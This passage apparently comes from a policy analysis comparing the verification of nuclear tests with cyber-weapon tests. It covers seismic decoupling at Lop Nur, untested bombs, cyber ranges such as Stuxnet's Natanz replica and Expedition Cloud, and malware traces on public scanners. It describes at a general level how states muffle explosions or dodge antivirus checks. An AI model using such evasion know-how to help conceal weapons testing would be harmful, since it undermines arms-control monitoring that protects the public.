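In an ordinary underground test the device sits tightly against the rock, and the shock wave crushes the rock around it. In a large enough cavity the hot gas spreads out before it pushes on the walls. The pressure on them is then low enough for the rock to flex and spring back instead of breaking, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Seismologists express the effect as a decoupling factor:

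true yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

The highest factor on record is about 70, according to the National Research Council's 2012 report, which Liang cites. It comes from a 1966 test called Sterling, in which the United States set off a 380-tonne nuclear device inside a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. With a factor of 70, the test would have looked like an explosion of about 5 tonnes, which is also the apparent yield at Lop Nur.

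Rock other than salt is less favourable, and the council's report puts the factor for cavities in it at 20 to 40. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-shaped chambers, based on experiments with chemical explosives. The table applies these factors to the apparent yields from the two formulas.

| Where the device goes off | Decoupling factor | True yield if it looked like 5 tonnes | True yield if it looked like 36 tonnes |
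|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly against the rock | 1 | 5 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| In a tunnel | 5–10 | 27–54 tonnes | 180–360 tonnes |
| In a cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 110–220 tonnes | 720–1,440 tonnes |
| In a cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |

Experts disagree about which row fits Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and therefore well suited to decoupling. Liang points out that China carried out its tests there in granite and other rock. The figures for hard rock seem the better guide, because salt on a dried-up lake bed is not a thick salt dome. With the Semipalatinsk formula, they imply a yield of at most about 220 tonnes. A larger test is possible only with suitable salt or an apparent yield closer to Dando's estimate.

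Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. A sphere of that size holds about 33,500 cubic metres, so miners working in granite would have to remove nearly 90,000 tonnes of rock. A smaller bomb needs a smaller cavity, since the volume required is roughly proportional to the yield. Salt seals much better than hard rock, which has cracks through which radioactive gas may leak to the surface and reveal the test even if no seismometer detects it.

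In theory, decoupling could hide much larger tests. An explosion of 10 kilotons, muffled by a factor of 20, would look like one of 500 tonnes, the limit of what the network can identify. But the cavity would have to be ten times as large as Kitov's, and somebody might notice the digging. The 500-tonne limit also may not hold at known test sites, where records of past explosions help. Two experts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, whom Liang quotes, think the network may detect explosions of a few tonnes or less there. A state that moves to a new site to avoid such comparisons has to build there unnoticed. Developers who hid AI training in smaller data centres would also be trying to stay below a detection threshold, but they would not need to dig a cavity.

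### Better instruments and visits to test sites

Analysts can find much more in old data by reprocessing it with waveform cross-correlation, in which a computer searches for signals that match the recorded waves of an earlier event in the same area. A match can reveal a signal otherwise lost in the noise. Kitov applied this technique to the CTBTO network's records for 21 to 23 June 2020. Using 76 earlier events as templates, he found 30 candidate events in the region around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists only one event for the three days, and Kitov considers it too strong to mistake for a hidden test.

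Most of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which Kitov takes as a hint of mining and other industrial work, but an analyst would still have to check them by hand. Small natural and industrial events are far more common than large ones, so lowering the detection threshold gives analysts more events to identify.

The United States is also trying to improve its methods. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a tunnel at its Nevada site. The experiment focused on recognising decoupled explosions, and the agency linked it to the alleged Chinese test. Researchers recorded it with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and instruments that sampled the air for chemicals and the tracers. If a decoupled explosion produces a distinctive combination of signals, monitors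 might recognise it even when the seismic waves are weak. The NNSA reported that the experiment had succeeded but gave no results. It will use the data to check its computer models.

Visits could help resolve questions that remote sensors cannot. In October 2026 CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the United States and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised earlier in the year. The Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites, according to *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a summary of Western reports by the Russian state agency Sputnik. China still refused any talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

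Meanwhile, the CTBTO was rehearsing on-site inspections, which it cannot yet carry out. *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (16 November 2026), Kommersant's interview with the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, describes an exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Some played the inspectors and others the state under inspection. Floyd was worried about governments considering a return to nuclear testing, but he spoke of the worldwide moratorium as still in place.

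Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a fallback in case the United States insists on testing. The nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitor them openly. This would bring the rule closer to what the network can identify, as the 1963 treaty did for the instruments of its time. They admit it would also weaken the norm against testing. A state could still use decoupling to muffle a test of several kilotons so that it appeared to be under the limit. Allowing small tests would therefore be safe only if observers could measure each one at close range.

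### Bombs built without a test

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was the first of its kind to explode. It used a simple gun design, in which a charge of ordinary explosive fired one piece of enriched uranium down a barrel into another, and together the pieces were enough to sustain a chain reaction. The designers had tested the gun with uranium that could not explode, and had measured how enriched uranium behaves in the laboratory. They were confident enough to skip a full test, which would have used up scarce uranium. Three weeks earlier, the United States had tested a plutonium bomb of a different design in New Mexico. Explosives had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, and the designers were much less sure that this would work.

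South Africa also chose the gun design. It drilled test shafts in the Kalahari desert, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed the site. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and South Africa called off the test under pressure from several governments. Monitoring had worked about as well as it can, but South Africa still built six bombs by the end of the 1980s. It dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk made the programme public in 1993, and nobody has confirmed that it ever tested one.

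A test can also come too late to serve as a warning. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Israel, which most experts believe has had nuclear weapons for decades, has never openly tested one.

However, untested bombs tend to be crude. The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tonnes and contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which only about one kilogram split. Its gun design doesn't work with plutonium, which gives off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would start before the two pieces had fully come together. A light missile warhead or a hydrogen bomb requires a more complicated design, which few governments would trust without testing it. But the Hiroshima bomb still had a yield of about 15 kilotons and destroyed a city. A test ban can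 therefore do a lot to stop governments from developing more advanced bombs, but much less to stop them from building a first one.

### Simulation and subcritical experiments

States that have tested in the past can do much of their weapons work without further nuclear tests. Brumfiel reports that US scientists use supercomputers to simulate how a warhead behaves and check its parts in experiments, some of them in tunnels once used for nuclear tests. In a subcritical experiment, they use chemical explosives on a small amount of plutonium in a way that cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

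Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on k, the average number of other atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. One initial split leads to an average of kⁿ splits in the nth round. If k is 2, about 80 rounds are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, and at roughly ten billionths of a second per round, this takes less than a millionth of a second. If k is 0.9, each round is on average smaller than the last, and the reaction dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, splits, including the first. The nuclear energy released is then negligible, so a distant seismometer could record at most a small chemical explosion.

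Liang writes that the countries that negotiated the test-ban treaty all understood it to prohibit any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, which means k above 1. Rodgers and Bermudez object that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that the line is hard to draw in practice. Outsiders would also struggle to police it, because an experiment just above the line can release less nuclear energy than the explosives that set it off. A state can also cross the line by accident. In 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C, which was supposed to produce little or no nuclear yield, exploded with the force of 500 tonnes of TNT.

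According to Piotrowski, simulation and subcritical experiments have let the United States, France and Britain modernise their arsenals without nuclear explosions. He thinks China could also expand its arsenal without further tests, since it has supercomputers and developed several of its present warheads in a series of 11 tests between 1990 and 1996. But the programs that simulate a warhead have to be checked against real explosions, and China has carried out only 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States. The further a new design departs from anything a country has tested, the less its scientists can rely on simulation. China might want new designs for low-yield weapons or for small warheads on hypersonic missiles.

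Very small tests could help with some of this work. Liang summarises what the National Research Council thought a state could learn at different yields:

- Experiments just above the line help with safety, with some problems in the computer programs, and with checking some simple fission weapons.
- Tests below 100 tonnes are useful for safety and for developing low-yield weapons without boosting, which means adding hydrogen gas to the core to raise the yield.
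- Tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton can help a state improve its implosion designs, check some untested ones, and try out compact weapons.

A test at Lop Nur with a true yield of 110 to 220 tonnes would fall near the bottom of the last range. It could have taught China something about compact weapons but would not have been a full trial of a hydrogen bomb. If the explosion was not decoupled and its yield was about 5 tonnes, it would have been useful mainly for safety or for a simple low-yield device. Rodgers and Bermudez add that China may have wanted to learn what signals a decoupled explosion produces, or may have intended a safety experiment that went wrong.

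How much a state gains from a small test depends on what it already knows. The United States would learn relatively little from one more explosion, and a state new to nuclear weapons can build a crude bomb without testing. China probably has more to gain from a hidden test than either, because it has a working arsenal but fairly little test data. This makes the American accusation plausible, but it does not strengthen the seismic evidence.

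## How cyber weapons are tested on closed ranges

A state can test a cyber weapon on the closed network of a cyber range, and from outside the building the test looks like any other work on computers. Hiding a nuclear test is much harder, because the state has to muffle the explosion, which can mean digging out tens of thousands of tonnes of rock.

### How a range works

The developers of a cyber weapon need to know whether it can get into the target network, stay there undetected and have the intended effect. A program can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It may get in but immediately set off an alarm, or stay hidden for months but then have no effect on the target machine.

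A test begins with a copy of the target. In *Downrange*, a survey of Chinese ranges for the Washington research centre CSET, Cary (2022) explains that most ranges consist of virtual machines, programs that each behave like a separate computer. The operator decides how the machines connect, which operating systems they run and what defences protect them. Virtual machines are cheap, so a range can grow quickly. Few ranges imitate a real network perfectly, but a close likeness is good enough for most users. To copy a particular network, the attackers must first learn its layout, for instance from stolen data.

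The team then runs the program against the copy and records what happens. They can install the target's security software to see whether it detects the program. Afterwards the operators restore every machine to its original state, change one thing and run the test again. Because the network is identical each time, any difference in the result comes from the change they made.

The US military has a large facility for this work, the National Cyber Range. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it between about 2009 and 2012. *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2015) lists evaluating the effectiveness of cyber weapons among the purposes of a range. Testers use a range partly because the same test on a working network could have catastrophic consequences. In 2015 the National Cyber Range could imitate a network of about 40,000 virtual machines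 and host four events at once at different levels of secrecy. Automation had cut the time an event took from weeks or months to hours or days. The staff could also clean any machine that had run hostile code so the next team could use it.

Cleaning a range after a cyber test makes verification harder. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive debris that inspectors could find much later. Once a cyber range has been cleaned, the only evidence may be the records that its owner chooses to keep.

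### Stuxnet and the borrowed centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. The United States and Israel developed it together, according to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), which relies on accounts from people who took part. By one estimate, developing it may have taken five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers.

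The worm had to break real machines, so its designers needed centrifuges like Iran's. Libya had handed over such centrifuges after giving up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and they were stored at a laboratory in Tennessee. American officials borrowed some to build a replica of Natanz. They spread the work over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff would not guess its purpose. The worm stayed inactive in the replica for days or weeks and then made the centrifuges destroy themselves. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), the journalist David Sanger describes officials bringing back the rubble of a centrifuge that computer commands alone had wrecked. He calls the replica full-scale, while The New York Times describes the first tests as small.

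Israel reportedly ran its own tests at Dimona, the guarded complex in the Negev desert that is central to its undeclared nuclear arms programme. The Hindu's *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), which reprints an earlier New York Times report, cites unnamed intelligence and military experts who said that Israel had spun centrifuges there virtually identical to those at Natanz. "The reason the worm has been effective is that the Israelis tried it out," one American expert said. Neither government would discuss the matter. The report dates Dimona's role to the previous two years, roughly 2009 and 2010, but the first attacks on Natanz were in 2008. If both dates are right, Israel tested later versions of the worm at Dimona.

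The tests seem to have worked. When centrifuges began to fail in 2008, the Iranians could not work out why, and one of the designers said the hope was that they would blame bad parts or incompetence. A later version temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. But in the summer of 2010 an engineer's computer carried the worm out of the plant, and a programming error let it keep copying itself around the world. Officials told President Obama that they suspected a change the Israelis had made.

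Tests on a replica of Natanz could show how Stuxnet would behave inside the plant, but they were poor predictors of what it would do on the open internet. Such prediction errors lend some support to Rowe and colleagues, who expect states to test their weapons on live networks as well.

### The generator in Idaho

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory attacked a 27-ton diesel generator through its controls in an experiment called Aurora. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the experiment, and its officials told CNN that it had involved controlled hacking into a replica of a power plant's control system (*Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say*, 2007). According to Waltman's *Aurora*, the test lasted three minutes after almost a year of planning, and the project cost more than two million dollars. The laboratory had already damaged a small motor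 in 2006. The full-scale test damaged 14 of the generator's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between engine and generator, according to Control Global's *18 years later* (2025).

Aurora was a demonstration for policymakers, and nobody presented it as a weapon test. Perry Pederson, who led the project, writes in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that he needed a way to explain the danger to officials without technical training. Some of the team treated the outcome as uncertain, but he says those who understood the physics "knew we were out to destroy a generator". A state developing a weapon could run the same experiment, and it would look the same from outside.

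Aurora shook a heavy machine and produced smoke, a greater physical effect than most cyber tests have, but outsiders still had little chance of noticing. The laboratory's desert site covers 890 square miles (about 2,300 square kilometres). A satellite passing over during those three minutes might have photographed some smoke, and an analyst would have seen only a broken diesel engine. Even the owner of damaged equipment can be unsure of the cause. Control Global describes an American data centre where switching by a local utility's equipment damaged the cooling motors. Nobody could tell whether this was an attack or an accident, because records were lacking.

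The public learned of Aurora because somebody disclosed it. In September 2007, the Associated Press obtained a video of the test marked "Official Use Only", according to the AP report quoted in Schneier's *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct*. CNN also showed the video but withheld some details at the department's request. The electricity industry had already received an official advisory in June.

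In 2014 the department released far more, perhaps by mistake. Scott Ainslie had asked for its files on Operation Aurora, a series of foreign cyberattacks with the same name as the generator test, and received 840 pages about the test instead. Pederson, who had written many of those pages, could not tell whether the release was deliberate.

### Expedition Cloud

The best-documented range for practising attacks on other countries is Expedition Cloud, a Chinese platform that the company CyberPeace built around 2021. Outsiders know of it only through a leak. Malware infected the computer of one of its developers and seems to have copied his files to an unprotected server, where researchers later found them. The files included source code, work reports and training material. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* reports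 that independent experts were highly confident the files were authentic.

The files describe replicas of "the real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina, including power, energy transmission and transport networks. Operators build each replica from a template, so they can recreate the same target repeatedly. In an exercise, a reconnaissance group first maps the network and looks for ways in. An attack group then uses the map to choose a route and carry out the operation.

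The platform records network traffic, every system's activity and the operators' decisions, so analysts can replay a whole attack and compare one team's attempt with another's. The documents treat these logs as the most valuable product of an exercise, ahead of the skills the operators gain. Cary, whom The Record interviewed, thinks the eventual aim is to automate attacks. Before then, the exercises would make attacks faster, because operators who have rehearsed on a copy of a network need less time inside the real one.

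*Critical strike*, the NetAskari blog post that first reported the leak, describes a written brief in which the client asks for capacity for 300 users and puts great emphasis on keeping the system hidden. NetAskari identifies the client as China's Ministry of Public Security, partly because the files contain a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments. The Record is more cautious and says that the documents do not name the authority that commissioned the platform and that CyberPeace could have sold it to several customers.

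The files also don't set out specific missions or describe particular hacking tools in any detail, which is the information an arms control monitor would most want. The "weapon images" they mention appear to be standard virtual machines for attackers to work from, which each customer could load with its own tools. So the leak shows that somebody built a platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries, but not which weapons anyone tested on it or how well they worked.

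### The four conditions

Whether a cyber weapon needs a range test depends on its target. Cary says that teams that want to damage physical systems precisely often need to rehearse, because attacking a substation or a gas pipeline requires deep knowledge of it. A program that only has to wipe files on ordinary office computers needs much less preparation, and a government that can tolerate failure may skip the test. A simple gun-type nuclear bomb may not need a test either, but a cyber attacker whose program fails can change it and try again.

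Cyber ranges differ from nuclear testing in what outsiders can detect. Outsiders can locate many of the ranges. Cary's survey identified ranges built or under construction in 19 of China's 34 provinces and examined in detail five with ties to the military or security services. One of the five, in the southern city of Guiyang, occupies four large buildings at No. 1 Data Security Road, and photographs of it have been published. However, Cary relied largely on what the owners and the government chose to publish, such as contracts, job advertisements and articles in state media. China's first national range, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2010, received less publicity, and Cary could not establish where it is or what became of it.

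An observer who finds the building learns almost nothing about the tests. The servers use about as much electricity running a hostile program as they do running a class for students. A seismologist can estimate the yield of a nuclear explosion from its seismic magnitude, but a cyber weapon that works on a range gives off no stronger signal than one that fails.

Expedition Cloud is a partial exception because some of it was connected to the internet. Its designers kept the sensitive data on an inner network, which sent data out only through one-way devices. The outer network included a relay server with a public address, and the brief called for 200 smaller stations around the world. NetAskari found that some machines at the addresses in the files were still running. One address had once belonged to a police department in Sichuan. But NetAskari got the addresses from the leak, and a connection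 to a well-protected server does not reveal what is being tested behind it.

Even if observers could see more, they would still have trouble telling offensive from defensive testing, because attackers and defenders use the same range. The mission statement on the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* page covers both the resilience of American systems and "the effectiveness of our offensive capabilities". In a 2021 contest in Chengdu, more than 30 teams spent 32 hours fighting for control of simulated power, transport and water systems. Participants included the Chinese military and public utilities. AI developers also use ranges to measure how well their models can hack.

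Researchers at the Idaho site have also done defensive work. *Cyberdefenses put to test at computer speed* (Behr, 2017) describes researchers using a replica of a Californian substation to test software that detects and blocks attacks automatically. Testing a defence requires attacking it, so a recording of the session might look much like one of a weapons test. In 2008 the laboratory worked with the German company Siemens to find weaknesses in its industrial controllers, which Siemens called routine security work. Stuxnet later exploited weaknesses in the same kind of controller, and The Hindu's report suggests that the cooperation gave the Americans a chance to find them.

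The last condition, timeliness, depends entirely on who talks and when. The table shows how long outsiders took to learn of each case.

| Case | Date of the work | How outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | before the first attacks in 2008 | unnamed officials and experts told journalists in 2011 and 2012 | about three years or more |
| Aurora | March 2007 | journalists obtained a video | six months |
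| Expedition Cloud | around 2021 | malware copied a developer's files | three to four years |

The table can include only cases that became public, so these delays probably make monitoring look better than it is. Aurora's organisers also wanted policymakers to know about the demonstration. Stuxnet is the only one of the three that led to a known attack, and the reports of its testing came long after the attacks had begun.

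### Tests that need physical equipment

A test that involves only software needs little more than computers and a copy of the target's programs, though buying even these sometimes attracts attention. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future, whom Cary cites, noticed a Chinese military unit buying foreign antivirus products and concluded that it probably wanted to find ways around them. But millions of ordinary customers buy the same products, and a careful government could have one of them make the purchase on its behalf.

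Attacks on machinery give monitors slightly more to observe, because the attackers may need a real machine to test on. Virtual machines can imitate the computers that control a centrifuge, but they can't show whether a real rotor will break. Cary says organisations seldom recreate a whole network in real hardware. But ranges for industrial control systems often include some real equipment because it makes the tests more accurate.

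A purchase reveals more when the equipment is rare. Few buyers have an innocent use for a uranium centrifuge, and governments have long watched the trade in them. A state that tried to buy the same model its rival uses would raise suspicion, possibly before it had tested anything. Buying a diesel generator or a grid controller would not, since factories and utilities buy them routinely. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, an American energy laboratory, links its cyber range to grid equipment and large batteries, and invites utilities to use it for security work. The purchase orders for such a facility would look the same if the buyer were planning an attack.

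A state can test a cyber weapon on rare machinery without making suspicious purchases. For Stuxnet, the United States used centrifuges that Libya had already surrendered, and it divided the tests among laboratories that had other reasons to handle nuclear equipment. Watching the trade in rare machinery could therefore only occasionally suggest that a state is interested in a particular kind of target. It could not support a ban on testing, since most cyber weapons target ordinary computers.

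### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors who entered a range would first need to know which network it imitated. They would then have to examine the program and the test logs to see what the program did and whether it worked. They could not learn this by touring the server room or counting the machines. They would also have to arrive before the staff cleaned the range, or trust that nobody had altered the logs. The Record mentions a 2018 paper in which Li Jianhua, a leading Chinese expert on cyber policy, recommends separating parts of a range so that its users can completely destroy sensitive information.

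A state badly wants to keep each of these items secret. The copied network would show the inspectors how much the host's spies had learned about the target. The program would show which weaknesses it relies on, and the other side can usually repair a weakness once it knows about it, which makes the weapon useless. If the host also trains its defenders on the range, inspectors might see copies of the host's own networks, including their faults.

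Inspectors cannot tell whether a cyber test was allowed without examining the program, so the host could not cover up the secret part the way it could cover its warheads under New START. Inspecting the known ranges would not be enough either, because a state can set up virtual machines in any building with enough computers and would probably move forbidden work away from inspected sites.

A state could instead check on its rival by hacking into the range. Borghard and Lonergan consider this much more dangerous than satellite photography. A satellite watches from a distance, while a hacker has to break into a sensitive government network and may take data. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it may be unable to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack, and it may retaliate. The spying state would also have to convince the other parties to the treaty that its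 stolen evidence was genuine.

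## Whether cyber tests leave traces that outsiders can find

Rowe and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at the US Naval Postgraduate School, think a closed range doesn't give a state all the testing it needs, and expect states to try their cyber weapons on real networks as well. The argument that cyber testing is invisible depends on closed ranges being enough. If states also test on real networks, those tests would be observable, though their traces would be much fainter than those of a nuclear explosion.

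### Why a state might test on real targets

Their argument, from 2011, runs as follows:

1. Cyber weapons are unreliable, because they depend on flaws in software and programmers keep fixing the flaws.
2. An unreliable weapon needs a lot of testing.
3. The more secret a test is, the less it resembles the real world and the worse it predicts how the weapon will perform there.
4. States will therefore try their weapons on real targets before a serious attack.
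5. Outsiders can detect these trials, and the breadth of the testing warns them of what is coming.

Tests on a replica can give misleading results. Feather, Wilf and Priest warn that testing a cyber defence in an isolated "sandbox" may not fully recreate the conditions in which it has to work. Stuxnet, for instance, worked in a replica of Natanz but later spread far beyond the plant.

The inference that unreliable weapons will lead to live trials is weaker. If a weapon depends on an unfixed flaw, a trial on a real target may reveal the flaw and let the victim repair it, whereas a nuclear test does not help anyone become immune to the bomb. Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues (2011) themselves describe this problem with cyber weapons in *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance*, the journal version of the argument, when they explain why the weapons are no use for deterrence: "revealing capabilities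 significantly impedes their effectiveness".

Suppose a weapon has a 60 per cent chance of working if nobody has tried it on a real network, and a live trial would raise this to 90 per cent. If the trial has a probability q of exposing the weapon, the chance of success afterwards is 0.9 × (1 − q), which is better than 60 per cent only if q is less than one in three. The developers would also compare a live trial with another week on a test range, which carries almost no risk of exposure. Some states will still choose the live trial, but the argument holds only if most of them do.

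Rowe and colleagues think that states will not try hard to hide their cyber attacks, because an attack with a political purpose works better if the victim knows who is behind it. But they expect states to carry out trials "unobtrusively". Monitors need the trials to be broad enough to notice, and a careful state will keep them as narrow as it can.

### Monitors, decoys and disk inspections

Rowe and colleagues propose three ways of finding the evidence. The most ambitious is to set up monitoring points, ideally one at the entrance to every important network in a country. Each would record traffic without interfering with it and report over separate, encrypted lines. If there was too much traffic to process, it would take random samples. Countries could share just the source, destination and size of each data packet, which are not very sensitive and remain visible even when the contents are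 encrypted.

Analysts would then look for political bias in the choice of targets. Most criminals attack whoever they can, whereas a state's targets should reflect its quarrels. One measure that Rowe and colleagues suggest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares an observed distribution with the expected one:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of attacks that a group of targets receives, q is the share it normally receives, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the monitors record 10,000 attacks a week, of which 100 normally hit one small country. In a week when 500 hit it, D = 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99), or about 0.04. The usual count varies by about ten through chance, which gives a D of about 0.00005, so the monitors would easily notice the change. But if a state tries its weapon on a single power station, the count rises from 100 to 101, and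 the monitors could not tell the trial from ordinary variation.

Analysts could also watch for telltale sequences, such as a wide sweep that maps many networks followed by closer mapping of a few, which Rowe and colleagues say criminals seldom do. Decoy sites that look like attractive targets and record everything an intruder does would also help. A decoy may well catch an attacker who is searching widely, but a team preparing to attack one substation has little reason to touch it.

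Inspectors would examine disks after a war, or under an agreement in which a country gave up its cyber weapons. American forces had already learned much about insurgent networks from computers they captured in Iraq and Afghanistan. Inspectors would start the host country's computers from their own discs, with devices that blocked writing to the drives, so that they could not plant evidence or a weapon. They would search for items such as stolen Windows source code, detailed maps of foreign networks, and tools that feed a program odd inputs until it fails. Rowe and colleagues had collected images of more than 2,000 drives from around the world to practise on. Files found on only one drive deserve a closer look, and random samples from the middle of files can quickly show what kind of data they contain.

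They compare this with the work of UN inspectors in Iraq, who found evidence of airlocks in supposed food factories. The comparison slightly overstates how incriminating the tools are, because few food factories need an airlock, but a company that tests its clients' security needs many of the tools on the inspectors' list. Inspectors also can't examine a disk unless the host state allows it or has been defeated, so what they find there is not an external signature.

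### Estonia before Georgia

Rowe and colleagues cite the 2007 attacks on Estonia as their example of live testing. The attacks on Georgia followed in August 2008, during its war with Russia, and overloaded mainly government websites with traffic.

The example doesn't fit the argument well. Flooding a website takes a lot of computers but need not exploit any hidden flaw, so an attacker has much less to test. Rowe and colleagues themselves report evidence that private interests in Russia were behind the attacks on Georgia. If so, volunteers may have learned from one campaign to the next, but no state would have been testing a weapon. The attacks on Estonia also had an obvious motive, since they began just after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial. Even someone who recognised them as a rehearsal could not have known that Georgia would be attacked next, more than a year later.

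Monitors would certainly have noticed both campaigns, which were broad, noisy and plainly political. Unfortunately, network monitoring works best against this kind of attack, which has the least need for testing beforehand.

### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Ukraine is a better case for the argument. Hackers cut off electricity there for up to six hours in December 2015, and cut power to parts of Kyiv for about an hour on 17 December 2016. The second attack used a program that researchers call Industroyer or CrashOverride. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malicious software to disrupt a power grid semi-autonomously.

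People often describe these attacks as trials, and the 2016 one resembles a trial in some ways. The blackout was brief and centred on one substation, and *Anatomy of an attack* calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the program could have done. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed the program in its 2017 report *CRASHOVERRIDE* and concluded that the developers had built it as a framework for attacking grids in other countries as well.

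However, Dragos later re-examined the attack and found that it had been meant to do much more. The hackers had also tried and failed to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. According to SecurityWeek, the Dragos researcher Joe Slowik believes the hackers wanted wider blackouts and physical destruction. If he is right, the effect was small because the hackers made a mistake, not because they chose to hold back.

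The failure supports Rowe and colleagues on one point, since it shows how unreliable such a weapon can be on a real grid. It also shows how hard it is to identify a trial. The hour-long blackout could have been a successful test or a failed attack, and even specialists who could examine the program changed their interpretation after the first analysis. The hackers themselves may not have distinguished between the two, since an attack on an enemy teaches the attacker something whether or not that was its purpose.

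Observers would have had even less evidence before the blackout. Dragos links the 2016 hackers to Sandworm, a group that targeted infrastructure companies in the United States and Europe in 2014 and Ukrainian utilities in 2015. The security company Mandiant describes Sandworm as a Russian military unit that also carries out espionage around the world. Someone who found Sandworm in a utility's network could not have told from its presence alone whether it was spying, preparing an attack or testing a tool.

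Attackers have to spend time in a network before they can damage the equipment it controls, because they need to learn how the equipment is arranged. This gives defenders a chance to find them, but spies also spend time in networks and often go unnoticed. In a series of espionage cases that Mandiant investigated, the intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. In many of these cases, the victims' logs did not go back far enough to show how the intruders had got in.

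If the 2016 Industroyer attack on Ukraine was a trial, it gave some warning, because Russia used a version of the malware there again in 2022. Analysts first described the original in mid-2017, so defenders had almost five years to study it. They could learn what kind of attack to prepare for, but not when it would come. The repeated choice of target would also fit two ordinary attacks on an enemy, with no trial.

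### Files in public malware collections

Developers sometimes leave traces on public scanning services, which Rowe and colleagues did not consider. Anyone can upload a suspicious file to a service such as VirusTotal, which checks it with dozens of antivirus programs. Similar services run the file in isolation and report what it does. Attackers can use both kinds of service to find out whether their own software will be caught.

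In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues searched the archive of one such service, Anubis, for signs of this. They started with 32 million submissions and removed bulk uploads and files that were already circulating. They then looked for groups of nearly identical programs submitted within a week of each other, which could mean that an author was making small changes and testing each version. Their software flagged 3,038 groups as likely development work. In one group, the author uploaded three versions in about 15 minutes, adding and then adjusting a check that would shut the program down if it was running inside Anubis.

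Antivirus software later found 228 of the flagged files on users' computers, on average 135 days after the upload. The uploads therefore left a trace of testing months before the attack. But the programs were not very sophisticated, and Graziano and colleagues point out that developers can avoid leaving this trace by using private scanners.

The archive also contained files from 12 well-known hacking campaigns, including Stuxnet. It had received a file from the Regin spying campaign 44 months before the public learned of the campaign. These files were already in use when somebody uploaded them, so the uploads don't show the weapons being developed. Nobody saw their significance at the time. In a later search of Cisco's collection, Graziano found that files from ten campaigns had been there an average of 458 days before anyone publicly connected them with the campaign. Security software had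 often marked them as harmful but given them a generic name. The uploaders may have been the attackers, or researchers who had come across the files.

Identification can take much longer. The Hacker News (2026) describes fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that introduces small errors into engineering and physics calculations. Somebody uploaded part of it to VirusTotal in October 2016, but the security company SentinelOne identified it only in April 2026, helped by a reference to it in files that hackers had apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. By then, the program could no longer run fully on modern versions of Windows.

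The most informative traces of testing come from the 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant with a program called Triton. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) describes a single user who had been trying out hacking tools in a malware testing environment since at least 2013. In 2014 the user tested four versions of one tool, changing it to get past antivirus software. The version that the fewest antivirus programs detected was tested again in 2017, and less than a week later the attackers used it inside the target's network. When a different tool kept failing on the target's computers, the attackers had it tested again and tried it on the target's network the next day.

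The attackers tested where outsiders could find the evidence, and they learned from failures on a real network, as Rowe and colleagues would predict. But those failures happened during the operation itself, not in an earlier trial that could have warned anyone. Investigators recognised the test files because they had already found the same files on the victim's computers. They then traced a user name to a person in Moscow and linked the work to a Russian government research institute. FireEye, which published these findings in October 2018, had strong evidence that the institute supported the intrusion but no specific evidence that the institute had written Triton itself. The tests FireEye described were mainly about getting past antivirus software, and they would not have shown an observer that the target was an industrial plant.

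### CosmicEnergy

CosmicEnergy, malware designed to switch equipment in electricity grids on and off, may be the closest thing to a weapon that escaped from a cyber range. According to The Record's *New Russia-linked malware can physically harm power grids, Mandiant reports*, someone with a Russian internet address uploaded it to VirusTotal in December 2021, and Mandiant described it publicly in May 2023. A comment in the code mentions "Solar Polygon", a project run by the Russian telecom company Rostelecom to train cyber security specialists.

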